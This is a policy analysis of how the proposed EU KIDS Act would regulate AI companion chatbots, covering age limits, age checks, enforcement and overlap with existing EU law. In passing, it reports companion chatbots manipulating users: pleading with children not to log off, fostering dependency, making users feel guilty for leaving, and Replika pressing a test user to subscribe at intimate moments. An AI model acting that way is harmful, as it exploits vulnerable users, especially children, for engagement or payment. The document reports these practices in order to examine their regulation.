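A provider would have to interpret any improvement carefully. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants who began with high dependence tended to have lower scores at the end. The researchers note that this could be regression to the mean, in which people with an extreme score tend to have a less extreme one the next time, even if nothing has helped them. A provider that surveyed its most dependent users, changed the app and surveyed them again would probably see an improvement whether or not the change had worked. It would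 need to compare them with a similar group who still had the old version.

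## Why is there a minimum age for social media but not for AI companions?

The Commission justifies the age limit for social media by citing the risks on certain platforms and the benefit of a single age across the EU. Neither reason explains why AI companions have no such limit, and there is too little evidence on children to show that companions are safer than social networks.

### What a child could do at 11, 14 and 16

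Article 6 would prohibit social networks and video-sharing platforms from giving an account to anyone under 15, with exceptions for supervised use. Article 14 would set no minimum age for AI companions, but it would require parental tools to enable and control access for children under 13.

| | Age 11 | Age 14 | Age 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | No account | Limited account that a guardian opens, for at most an hour a day | Own account |
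| Video-sharing platform | No account; restricted access through a parent's account on services made for younger children | Limited account that a guardian opens, for at most an hour a day | Own account |
| AI companion | Only if a guardian enables and controls it | Yes, without a guardian | Yes, without a guardian |

The design duties protect all three children on every service in the table, because those duties apply until a user turns 18.

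According to Dreyer, the exceptions to the account rule let a guardian open an account for a 13- or 14-year-old, but the guardian must be able to approve new contacts in advance and cap their number. The guardian can shorten the one-hour daily limit but cannot extend it. Younger children can have restricted video access from age 3, also for at most an hour a day. This access comes without recommendations or search, and the provider must publish a risk assessment first. Smalley adds that providers would have to build the parental tool themselves and make it simple to use.

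The contrast between the rules for social media and AI companions is greatest at age 14. A girl that age could spend an hour on Instagram, with contacts her mother had approved, and then talk to a companion for the rest of the evening without asking anyone. Her mother could probably limit her time with the companion using the guardian tools in Chapter III, but only if she knew about the app. Some companies are already stricter than the proposal would require. For example, ITIF reports that Meta lets teenagers use its AI characters only if a parent approves.

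For 11-year-olds, the companion rule is in one respect stricter than the social media rule. Article 14 covers access to the companion itself, so a provider could not avoid the parental tools by letting children chat without an account. Article 6 covers accounts, and Dreyer notes that it sets no age limit for using a service without one, so an 11-year-old could still watch YouTube without logging in.

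Data protection law would also give some parents a say. Dreyer points out that in Germany, a 15-year-old opening a social media account would still need a parent's consent to the processing of personal data. The same requirement can apply to a 14-year-old using a companion app if the provider relies on consent to process the data.

### Which features trigger the age limit

The account limit applies to social networks and video platforms that pose a risk to minors' privacy, safety or protection. Dreyer lists features that would establish such a risk:

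- livestreaming to an open audience
- contact with unknown users
- recommendations based on profiling
- recommendations or contact suggestions from outside a user's own subscriptions
- designs that encourage heavy use

One of these features is enough for the age limit to apply. Every platform with a wide reach today has at least one, so Dreyer expects the limit to apply more or less everywhere. Small and new services get no exemption, and the Commission could add features to the list without a new law.

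Companion apps can have some of these features too. Replika's daily rewards and rising levels encourage heavy use, and an app with thousands of characters may well recommend new ones based on past chats. Article 6 excludes such apps because of the type of service they are, whatever their features. Adding features to the list would not change this, since the list applies only to social networks and video platforms. To cover companion apps, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the article itself.

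### How providers would check ages

Chapter V sets out when a provider must verify a user's age and when an estimate is enough. LaCasse's report on the launch described verification for new social media and video accounts and estimation for existing ones. According to Dreyer, providers would have six months from the date the law starts to apply to find out which existing account holders are under 15, and would then have to deactivate every account whose holder's age they could not establish. They could skip the check only if they were already highly certain of the holder's age, for instance because the user had stored a credit card or had opened the account 16 years ago.

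Companion apps would also have to use age assurance, but an estimate based on behaviour or bank card information seems to be enough. The ages that matter are 13, when the parental tools are no longer compulsory, and 18, when a provider may lift the design duties. A bank card is useful evidence that someone is an adult, but of little help in telling a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old. The age check is therefore likely to be weakest at 13, the age below which the proposal relies on parents.

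OpenAI already estimates the ages of ChatGPT users. According to ITIF, the system uses signals such as how long the account has existed and what times of day the user is active. Users who appear to be minors get a version with more content filters. Adults mistaken for minors have to take a selfie for a face scan, which is more intrusive than the initial estimate.

As a rough calculation, suppose an app's age estimates are correct on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of two years. If the app treated everyone with an estimate of 18 or more as an adult, it would wrongly let through about 31% of people who had just turned 17. Raising the cut-off to 21 would reduce this to about 2%. But the app would then treat about 84% of people who had just turned 19 as minors, and they would have to prove their age or accept the children's version.

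### What privacy critics object to

A user can prove their age without revealing much by showing a document once to a trusted app, which then confirms to each service only that the user is old enough. The Commission has urged member states to roll out age verification by 31 December 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis *The EU Commission's Approach to Age Verification*.

Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EU's independent data protection authority, doubts that the technology is ready. He strongly supports EU-wide protection for young people but wants fewer age barriers and more safe features for everyone, as Meineck reported in *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen* (2026). His opinion of 12 November warns that the proposal in effect promotes age checks across services that people need for everyday life. He notes that users can easily get round such checks,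 for example with a VPN, which can make a connection appear to come from another country. A guardian would need digital proof of parental responsibility to open a limited account, but such proof does not exist yet. Wiewiórowski wants these duties to wait until working solutions are available throughout the EU.

Groups that agree on little else raise similar objections. Schmon (2026), in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy*, writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the law would expand intrusive age verification and undermine all users' privacy. The technology industry association CCIA, whose members have a commercial interest in lighter rules, calls privacy trade-offs unavoidable in Peters's *EU Online Age Checks Make Privacy Trade-Offs Unavoidable, CCIA Europe Warns* (2026). Meineck's *So breit ist die Kritik an Alterskontrollen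 im EU Kids Act* (2026) collects warnings from groups that hardly share that interest: the German child protection association, parents' groups and the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club.

Of these objections, circumvention is less of a worry for companions where the protected version is the default, because a child would have to pass as an adult to lose it. Privacy is at least as much of a worry, because a companion provider estimating age from behaviour could draw on some of a user's most private conversations, whereas a social network would look at posts and contacts. The law could bar providers from using the content of chats as evidence of age, leaving them with account data and payment details.

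The British technology researcher Michael Veale argues in a paper that the proposal could force even harmless providers to check ages and could endanger children in difficult families, according to Meineck's *Vier unbequeme Fragen an den Kids Act* (2026). The second risk applies directly to parental control of companions, since an 11-year-old who is afraid of his father might need that father to switch on the chatbot he wants to confide in. A chatbot is a poor substitute for a helpline or a teacher, but the parental rule still depends on the guardian acting in the child's interest.

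### What the French survey found

The French survey that YouGov carried out for the think tank interface also asked teenagers about time and mood, as Galissaire reports.

Among teenagers who used companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like. The figure was 57% for AI built into social media and 45% for general-purpose tools. Half of regular companion users reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all teenagers surveyed. Galissaire warns that the figures on time spent don't measure addiction, and that those on negative emotions don't prove companions cause distress, since unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek them out.

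Of the teenagers familiar with generative AI, 89% named at least one benefit. Those familiar with it used it mainly to find information, save time and do schoolwork.

The parents' answers are the most relevant to Article 14. Only 32% felt they had enough support in guiding their children's use of generative AI, and 42% said they received none. Among parents whose children used it, 44% were not comfortable with that. A rule that relies on these parents will work much better if they get help.

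The survey is limited as a basis for EU law because it covers one country, relies on self-reports and includes few children in the youngest group. If YouGov surveyed about the same number of children at each age, about 277 of the 970 were 11 or 12, and about 44 of those (16%) regularly used companions. The margin of error on the 16% would be around four percentage points either way. The 14% of AI users that age who confided in these tools would be fewer than 40 children.

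A more important limit for the question of a minimum age is that the survey was about generative AI and has no comparable figures for social networks. It can show that some young children use companions and that many teenagers regret the time they spend on them, but not whether companions are more or less risky than Instagram.

### Is the difference justified?

Galissaire asks why the proposal would bar children under 13 from holding accounts on certain platforms but let them use companions under parental supervision. She accepts that the two technologies carry different risks and may need different safeguards, but argues that lawmakers should base such distinctions on evidence, not on assumptions about which technology is more dangerous. Depending on the evidence, her argument could support a minimum age for companions or looser rules for social media.

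The European Commission wants to harmonise national rules, which may indirectly help explain why AI companions have no minimum age. The national age limits now in dispute concern social media, so there was less to harmonise on companions.

The Commission's expert panel probably influenced this difference too. Parliament had asked the panel to consider extending its proposed under-13 ban to companions. The panel instead recommended that children under 13 have no unsupervised access to social media and other digital services, including AI companions, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026). Article 14 closely follows that recommendation. The panel also highlighted 13 as the age for social media, as Schaefer (2026) reported in *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*, but the Commission chose 15 for independent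 accounts. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the Commission being stricter than the panel on social media, rather than more lenient on companions.

A further argument for treating them differently is that a companion's provider controls the system that writes every reply and can redesign it. A social network does not write the messages that strangers send to a child, so keeping younger children out may be the surest protection there. However, this argument depends on design rules working, and no test can yet reliably predict which designs will make children dependent. Doubts about such tests strengthen the case for an age limit on companions.

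The other argument is that a common age limit eases peer pressure to use social media. A child whose classmates make plans on Instagram misses out by staying off it, but misses less if the classmates are kept off too. An AI companion is just as useful to a child whose friends don't have one, so parents can more easily refuse it on their own, provided they know about it.

A common age limit could also lead children who cannot open social media accounts to turn to companions, which would still be available with a parent's permission at 12 and without it at 13. It is too early to know whether this would happen, but regulators could find out by surveying the same children before and after the account limit takes effect.

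The rule for children under 13 is defensible on present evidence, but the sudden change at 13 is harder to justify. A child would go from full parental control of a companion to no compulsory control on that birthday, while the social media rules have a two-year intermediate stage. Parliament and the Council could add a similar stage for companions, in which a guardian could set time limits and the provider would have to explain the app to the guardian. A stricter rule requiring a guardian's permission at that age might deter teenagers who need to talk about a problem at home.

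### The case against any age limit

ITIF opposes both compulsory age checks for all chatbot users and bans for minors. It argues that social media and chatbots are very different, and that lawmakers are reusing a policy that already failed to target the risks of social media. It notes that companions are available when a lonely child cannot reach a friend or relative, but accepts that they also bring serious new risks. It cites a 2025 Stanford study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental health advice. An age limit would cut off these children as well as those it was meant to protect.

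ITIF would prefer a "child flag". A parent would set a phone or tablet once to show that its user is a child, and the device would signal this to apps and websites. Providers would not need to collect identity documents or face images. ITIF intends the flag to block access to age-restricted content, but a companion app could also use it to switch on the protected version.

An optional flag would give everyone the adult version until a parent acted, which is the reverse of the KIDS Act's default. Parents who underestimate their children's use of AI might not see a reason to set it. The flag would still be a useful addition, because it could signal to a companion app that a user was 12 without anyone having to guess from the user's behaviour.

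A minimum age can also be challenged on fundamental rights grounds. On 14 August 2026 the French Constitutional Council struck down a provision that would have barred under-15s from social media, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. It held that the ban restricted freedom of expression and communication in a way that was not appropriate, necessary or proportionate, and that lawmakers had not provided the privacy safeguards that age checks would need. The ruling doesn't decide whether the KIDS Act is lawful, but opponents can make the same arguments at EU level.

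These arguments count more heavily against the minimum age the Commission proposed for social media than against one for AI companions, which it left out. A ban on social media accounts cuts teenagers off from other people and from public debate, while a ban on companions would mostly restrict conversations with a product. The difference is smaller for general conversational chatbots, which children also use to find information, and an age limit that covered them would be much harder to defend.

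Wiewiórowski's position lies between a ban and the status quo. He argues that protecting children doesn't necessarily mean excluding them, and he asks lawmakers to examine whether safe design without age checks, combined with tools for parents, would be equally effective. The rules on companions are already closer to this approach than the rules on social media are. To follow his advice fully, providers would have to give adults the same protection from manipulative designs, which would remove one of the main reasons for companion apps to check ages.

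### When the chatbot is inside a social network

Both access rules can apply to a product like My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. For an 11-year-old, the account rule would usually determine access. If Snapchat counts as a social network, the child cannot have an account and so cannot use the chatbot, even with a parent's approval. The same parent could enable a separate companion app that offers much the same kind of conversation.

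A 14-year-old with a limited account would find the embedded chatbot switched off but could turn it on. *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the act as one that would "switch off AI chatbots for minors", which fits this case best but would be wrong for separate companion apps. Time spent with the embedded chatbot would presumably count towards the daily hour, because the limit applies to the whole service. It is less clear whether the chatbot would be a "contact" that a guardian has to approve, though treating it as one would be sensible because it appears in the same list as the child's friends.

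A company could avoid the one-hour limit by moving its chatbot into a separate app. A 14-year-old could then use the chatbot for any length of time, and the ban on displaying it prominently inside the social network would not cover the new app. The duties on simulated relationships and memory would still apply. Lawmakers could discourage such a move by extending any time limit to the separate app when the social network's provider also runs it.

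A companion app could also meet the definition of a social network. Users of some companion apps write characters for one another, and an app that let them follow each other, share chats and comment might qualify. Children under 15 could then lose the right to open their own accounts on it because of the other users, even though the companion itself had not changed.

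## How would the rules fit with existing EU law, and who would enforce them?

The AI Act, the DSA, data protection law and consumer law already apply to AI companions. Each covers some of the Commission's concerns, but none directly addresses chatbots that make children depend on them. The KIDS Act would add to these laws, and its Article 34 would give enforcement to existing authorities rather than a new regulator.

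### What the AI Act bans and requires

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2025, and two of the bans could apply to AI companions. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The other covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system also materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

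Those conditions are hard to meet in an ordinary case of dependency. If a companion pleads with a 13-year-old not to log off and she stays another ten minutes, the plea is manipulative and changed what she did, but ten minutes is not significant harm. An authority would have to show that the combined effect of many such evenings was likely to cause her significant harm. Under Article 14 of the KIDS Act, it would only have to show that the design was likely to create emotional dependency.

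The Commission's guidelines on Article 5, also from February 2025, suggest that the existing bans can apply to some companions. They give the example of an AI system that imitates human emotional responses in a way that fosters unhealthy attachment in children. The guidelines are not binding, and a court might require stronger proof of harm than they imply. Still, a regulator could act against the worst products without waiting for the KIDS Act.

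The AI Act also requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. That duty took effect in August 2026. Providers must give the information by the first interaction and need not repeat it. The disclosure helps a child who thinks a person is typing, but most Replika users know that it is software and grow attached to it anyway.

The AI Act's heaviest duties, such as formal risk management, apply to "high-risk" systems on a fixed list, which includes those used for recruitment and exam marking. Companionship is not on the list. A companion that infers a user's mood from the sound of their voice might qualify, because the list includes emotion recognition from biometric data, but one that only reads text would not.

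The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation of 8 July that amended the AI Act, was meant to simplify how the Act takes effect and changed little for companions. During the negotiations, both institutions supported a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Such a ban is very important for children's safety and would apply to a companion that generates pictures, but it would not cover a chatbot that makes a child dependent without producing anything illegal.

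### Why the DSA fits a stand-alone chatbot poorly

The DSA's duty to protect minors applies to "online platforms", which the law defines as services that store information for their users and spread it to the public at their request. Replika doesn't obviously do either, because its own system writes the replies and only one person reads them.

Character.AI fits the DSA more closely, because its users write characters and publish them for others. The DSA could cover the library of characters, including how the company recommends them to minors, but it is unclear whether it would cover the private conversations. The DSA applies more easily to a chatbot inside a social network, because the network has to manage the risks of its own features.

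Size can also bring a chatbot under the DSA. *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU’s strictest platform rules* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that ChatGPT would become the first AI chatbot in the law's top tier. The designation followed on 31 August, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The top tier includes both platforms and search engines. Both must assess and reduce systemic risks to minors, but only platforms have Article 28's specific duty to protect minors.

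As a result, the all-purpose assistant with a huge audience now has DSA duties towards children, while a romance app with two million users may have none. The KIDS Act would remove that difference because Article 14 would apply to both.

### Data protection and the Replika case

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has taken the best-known European action against an AI companion. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Luka asked new users for their name, email address and gender but did not check their age or block those who said they were minors. The Garante also objected to replies from Replika that were unsuitable for children.

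In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that, at the time of the order, the company had not identified a legal basis for its data processing, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had no age checks despite claiming to exclude minors. It also found that the age checks Luka had since introduced were still deficient. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how the company handled personal data when developing and training the system.

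The case shows that authorities can enforce data protection law quickly and forcefully. The Garante stopped the processing before settling the details, though the fine took more than two more years. It could act alone because Luka had no EU establishment that would have made another country's authority responsible.

But every finding was about how data was handled. A company could fix all of them by documenting its legal basis, rewriting its privacy policy and checking ages properly, while its chatbot character kept telling a lonely 16-year-old that nobody else understands him. Data protection law does require processing to be fair, and an authority might argue that using a child's confidences to deepen attachment is unfair, but that would be harder to establish than a missing age check.

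Galissaire writes that data protection authorities would remain responsible for personal data under the KIDS Act. The rule on conversational memory would therefore involve two supervisors. One would check whether the chatbot uses earlier conversations in later ones, while the data protection authority would check whether the provider may store those conversations at all.

### What consumer law adds

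The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that lead consumers to decisions they would not otherwise have made. It also protects groups who are vulnerable because of their age and prohibits advertising that directly urges children to buy something. BEUC found that Replika pressed a test user to subscribe at moments of intimacy, which is the sort of conduct the directive was meant to prevent.

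The directive may cover more than purchases. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, is also a decision the directive covers. By that reasoning, a companion's reply that makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye could be an unfair practice even on a free app. National consumer authorities would have to bring such a case and base it on general terms such as "undue influence".

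The table sets the existing laws beside the proposal.

| Law | What it could reach in an AI companion | Main gap | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation, exploiting a child's age | Significant harm must be likely | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Failing to disclose that the user is talking to AI | Users who know can still become dependent | 3% or €15 million |
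| DSA | Embedded chatbots, shared characters, very large services | Private chats in stand-alone apps | 6% |
| Data protection law | Unlawful use of data, missing age checks | How the character behaves | 4% or €20 million |
| Consumer law | Pressure to buy, perhaps pressure to stay | Depends on general terms and national action | At least 4% in coordinated cross-border cases |
| KIDS Act, as proposed | Simulated relationships, memory, placement | Not yet law | 6%, according to press reports |

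When a law caps fines at either a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum, the higher amount is usually the maximum. Under the AI Act, the lower amount is the maximum for small and medium-sized firms.

Existing laws have not been enough so far. *EU lawmakers raise pressure to crack down on AI-fueled online harm* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in January 2026 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission why enforcement of the AI Act, data protection law and the DSA was so weak, citing the risks of companion chatbots. Their complaint can support either side of the argument over the KIDS Act. If the existing rules are too vague to enforce, clearer ones would help. But if the authorities lack the staff and will to enforce them, another law would mostly add to the rules that go unenforced.

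### Article 34 and the two supervisory systems

Article 34(1) would put social networks, video-sharing platforms, gaming platforms and app stores under the DSA's supervision system. Article 34(2) would put AI companions and general conversational chatbots under the AI Act's supervision system. Games that are not platforms fall outside both, so member states would have to name an authority for them.

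Under the DSA, the European Commission supervises very large platforms and search engines. A national authority in each member state, the Digital Services Coordinator, oversees the rest. A platform generally answers to the coordinator of the country where it is based, which gives Ireland a large share of the work.

The AI Act relies on market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that checks whether toys and electrical goods are safe. They can demand documents, test a product, order the provider to fix it and, if that fails, take it off the market. Unlike a Digital Services Coordinator, such an authority can act against a product sold in its country wherever the provider is based, so a Spanish authority would not have to wait for an Irish one. But authorities in the 27 member states might disagree about how affectionate a chatbot may be.

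At EU level, the Commission's AI Office also supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models that many chatbots run on. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office's share of the work on chatbots would depend on how the AI Act divides tasks. In its November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, the Commission wanted the office to supervise AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as those built into very large platforms and search engines. The Council kept this idea in its negotiating position, with exceptions for fields such as policing and banking. Under that division, the AI Office would supervise ChatGPT, while a national authority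 would supervise a small companion app that uses another company's model.

There is a good case for supervising chatbots this way. The duties in Article 14 resemble product safety rules, with a risk check before release and monitoring afterwards. Much of a chatbot's clingy behaviour can come from how its model was trained, so it helps if the authority examining the app belongs to the same system as the one that can examine the model. The Future of Life Institute supports building on the AI Act.

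The weak point in enforcement is that market surveillance authorities may employ engineers and product lawyers but nobody who knows much about children, whereas Digital Services Coordinators have worked on protecting minors since 2024. Some countries can reduce this problem by giving both jobs to one body. Germany's Federal Network Agency houses the country's coordinator, and the government also chose it to lead on the AI Act.

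Many countries also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their AI Act authorities, and the European Parliament complained in its 2025 resolution of significant delays in appointing Digital Services Coordinators. Companion providers could therefore face much weaker enforcement in some countries than in others.

### Fines, audits and deadlines

LaCasse reported at the launch that fines could reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue, the same limit as in the DSA. That report says the enforcement rules are for very large platforms, including those that offer companions and chatbots. The leaked draft was broader. Two days before the launch, Euractiv's *Von der Leyen prévoit des amendes pour les entreprises de la tech* named AI chatbot providers, social networks and online games as companies that could face the fine.

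If the 6% limit applies to all chatbot providers, the maximum fine for breaching Article 14 would be slightly lower than the maximum for breaching the AI Act's bans. A company with a worldwide turnover of €500 million could be fined up to €30 million under the KIDS Act, compared with €35 million under the AI Act for prohibited manipulation and €15 million for failing to disclose that a chatbot is AI. Authorities usually impose fines far below these limits.

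LaCasse describes several further requirements:

- Platforms would submit compliance plans to the Commission.
- An independent auditor would examine any new product or service, and the Commission could order corrections on the basis of the audit.
- The Commission would have to finish investigations within 90 days.
- Very large platforms would pay a fee towards the cost of supervision.

Von der Leyen called this "reversing the burden of proof".

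The 90-day limit would be a major change from current practice. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta over the protection of minors in May 2024 and reached only a preliminary finding on under-13s in April 2026. Ninety days is enough to establish whether a chatbot uses old conversations or pleads with users to stay, but it is very little time to prove that a design is likely to create dependency, unless the provider's own tests and monitoring data already suggest it. The deadline would therefore favour cases about visible behaviour, for which the evidence is also strongest.

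The audits would partly meet the Future of Life Institute's demand for independent verification. But if the audits and the fee apply only to very large platforms, neither would cover most dedicated companion apps. The fee would then fund the Commission's supervision of very large platforms, while national authorities would supervise Replika and its smaller competitors from their ordinary budgets.

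### When the chatbot sits inside another service

Article 34 divides enforcement by type of service, which becomes awkward when one service contains another, as Snapchat does with My AI. The Commission already supervises Snapchat as a very large platform and has opened formal proceedings over its protection of minors, as Galissaire notes. My AI would also have its own duties as a chatbot under Article 14.

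The most natural way to divide enforcement would be by conduct. If Snapchat pinned the chatbot to the top of a child's contact list, the DSA supervisor would handle it, because Snapchat, as the host, controls the list. If My AI told the child it had missed her, the AI Act supervisor would handle it. In this case both supervisors might be parts of the Commission, since the DSA's enforcement teams and the AI Office belong to the same directorate-general. The two units would still have to agree on who leads.

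Oversight of smaller services could be even more divided. For example, a Polish studio's game might include a talking character supplied by an American company. If a Spanish father complained that the character kept his son up at night, his complaint might be split among four authorities. The authority for games might look at the rewards for playing daily, a market surveillance authority at what the character says, the AI Office at the model behind it, and a data protection authority at the stored conversations.

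Article 34(7) is meant to prevent this kind of confusion by calling on the Commission, the member states and the national authorities concerned to coordinate. Experience with data protection suggests that this general duty, though sensible, may not be enough. National data protection authorities cooperated so slowly on cross-border complaints that the EU passed a separate law in 2025 to speed up the process. The KIDS Act could avoid the same problem by naming a lead authority for each embedded chatbot, most simply the one that supervises the host, and by requiring whichever authority first receives a complaint to pass it on within a set time.

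### Is there too much overlap?

The technology industry association CCIA argues that the proposal "creates legal overlap and duplication" that would weaken protection for children, LaCasse reports. Galissaire, who does not share the industry's commercial interest, also points out that one product or design feature could fall under the DSA, the KIDS Act, the AI Act and possibly consumer law.

For social networks, the overlap with the DSA is large because the new rules would add to that law's general duty to protect minors. Defenders say this overlap is intended. A week before the launch, a senior Commission official said that a clearer list of what platforms may and may not do could speed up DSA enforcement (Brandstätter, 2026, *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don’ts list, EU official says*). An authority can check more easily whether autoplay is off than whether a platform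 offers a "high level" of safety.

The objection is much weaker for stand-alone companions, because the DSA barely applies to them. The KIDS Act's rules for them would overlap mainly with the AI Act. A chatbot that manipulates a child into dependency could breach both Article 5 of the AI Act and Article 14 of the KIDS Act, and the same supervisory system would handle both breaches.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing someone twice for the same offence, but in its 2022 *bpost* judgment the EU's Court of Justice allowed two sets of proceedings only if certain conditions are met. The rules must make it predictable that both can apply, the authorities must coordinate closely and act at about the same time, and the combined penalty must be proportionate. If authorities ignored the coordination duty in Article 34(7), a provider fined twice would therefore have a good argument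 for overturning the second fine.

Nobody can yet compare the text of the planned Digital Fairness Act with the KIDS Act proposal, but Galissaire expects the two to address many of the same design practices. In its 2025 resolution, the European Parliament wanted the Digital Fairness Act to cover addictive design, loot boxes, in-app currencies and dark patterns, which are interfaces that trick or push people into choices. The Commission has now put rules on addictive design and spending into the KIDS Act. If the two laws define addictive design differently, a company might have to apply two tests to the same feature.

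Even so, the Digital Fairness Act, as consumer law, could protect adults who use companions, which the KIDS Act cannot. Under the KIDS Act, a lonely 19-year-old who proves his age loses the protection against simulated relationships, though he may need it as much as he did at 17. The tidiest arrangement would be for the Digital Fairness Act to borrow the KIDS Act's definitions and extend its least controversial bans to everyone, such as the ban on pleading with users not to leave.

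### The burden on small developers

The day after the launch, Euronews published a warning that more rules could hold back smaller European developers. The concern has some basis, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If risk checks, age assurance and legal advice cost €200,000 a year, that would be 10% of annual revenue for a firm with €2 million in sales, and 0.02% for one with €1 billion. Large American companies also tend to have more data for estimating a user's age, while a start-up would probably have to buy the service.

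Yet the law would impose the same duties on American providers, such as Replika and Character.AI, as on a competitor in Lyon. A single EU regulation may help the Lyon firm, which would otherwise have to follow a growing number of national laws that only large companies have the lawyers to track.

Small firms would also be exempt from monitoring after release, and fines would stay in proportion because they are limited to a percentage of turnover. At 6%, a firm with a turnover of €5 million would risk at most €300,000. Practical support would probably help most. For example, the AI Office could publish a free set of test conversations and a standard form for the risk evaluation, which would lower costs without reducing protection.

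### Companies that do not aim at children

Peter Caddock's warning in Euronews that the law could bind companies whose services are not meant for children accurately describes the law. The chatbot duties depend on whether minors can access a system, whatever audience the provider intends. A company that offers office workers a writing assistant on an open website would have to switch off memory for every user whose age it had not established.

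The Replika case shows why the Commission would not want to rely on a company's stated intentions. Luka, Replika's developer, said the service was not for minors but did nothing to keep them out. A law that exempted every provider whose terms of service exclude minors would exempt most companion apps. The DSA uses a similar test of whether minors can access a service, so platforms have worked with the idea for some years.

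The rules would still burden harmless services and their users, who would have to show how old they are to use functions that pose little risk. Some of these companies could easily avoid the burden. For example, an assistant that employers buy for their staff is hardly accessible to children if only the employer can create accounts. For open services, guidance could set out when a provider may conclude from the nature of the product and its actual users that minors are very unlikely to use it. This might cover a tax-law chatbot, but it would not cover a chatbot that features an anime girlfriend on its front page.
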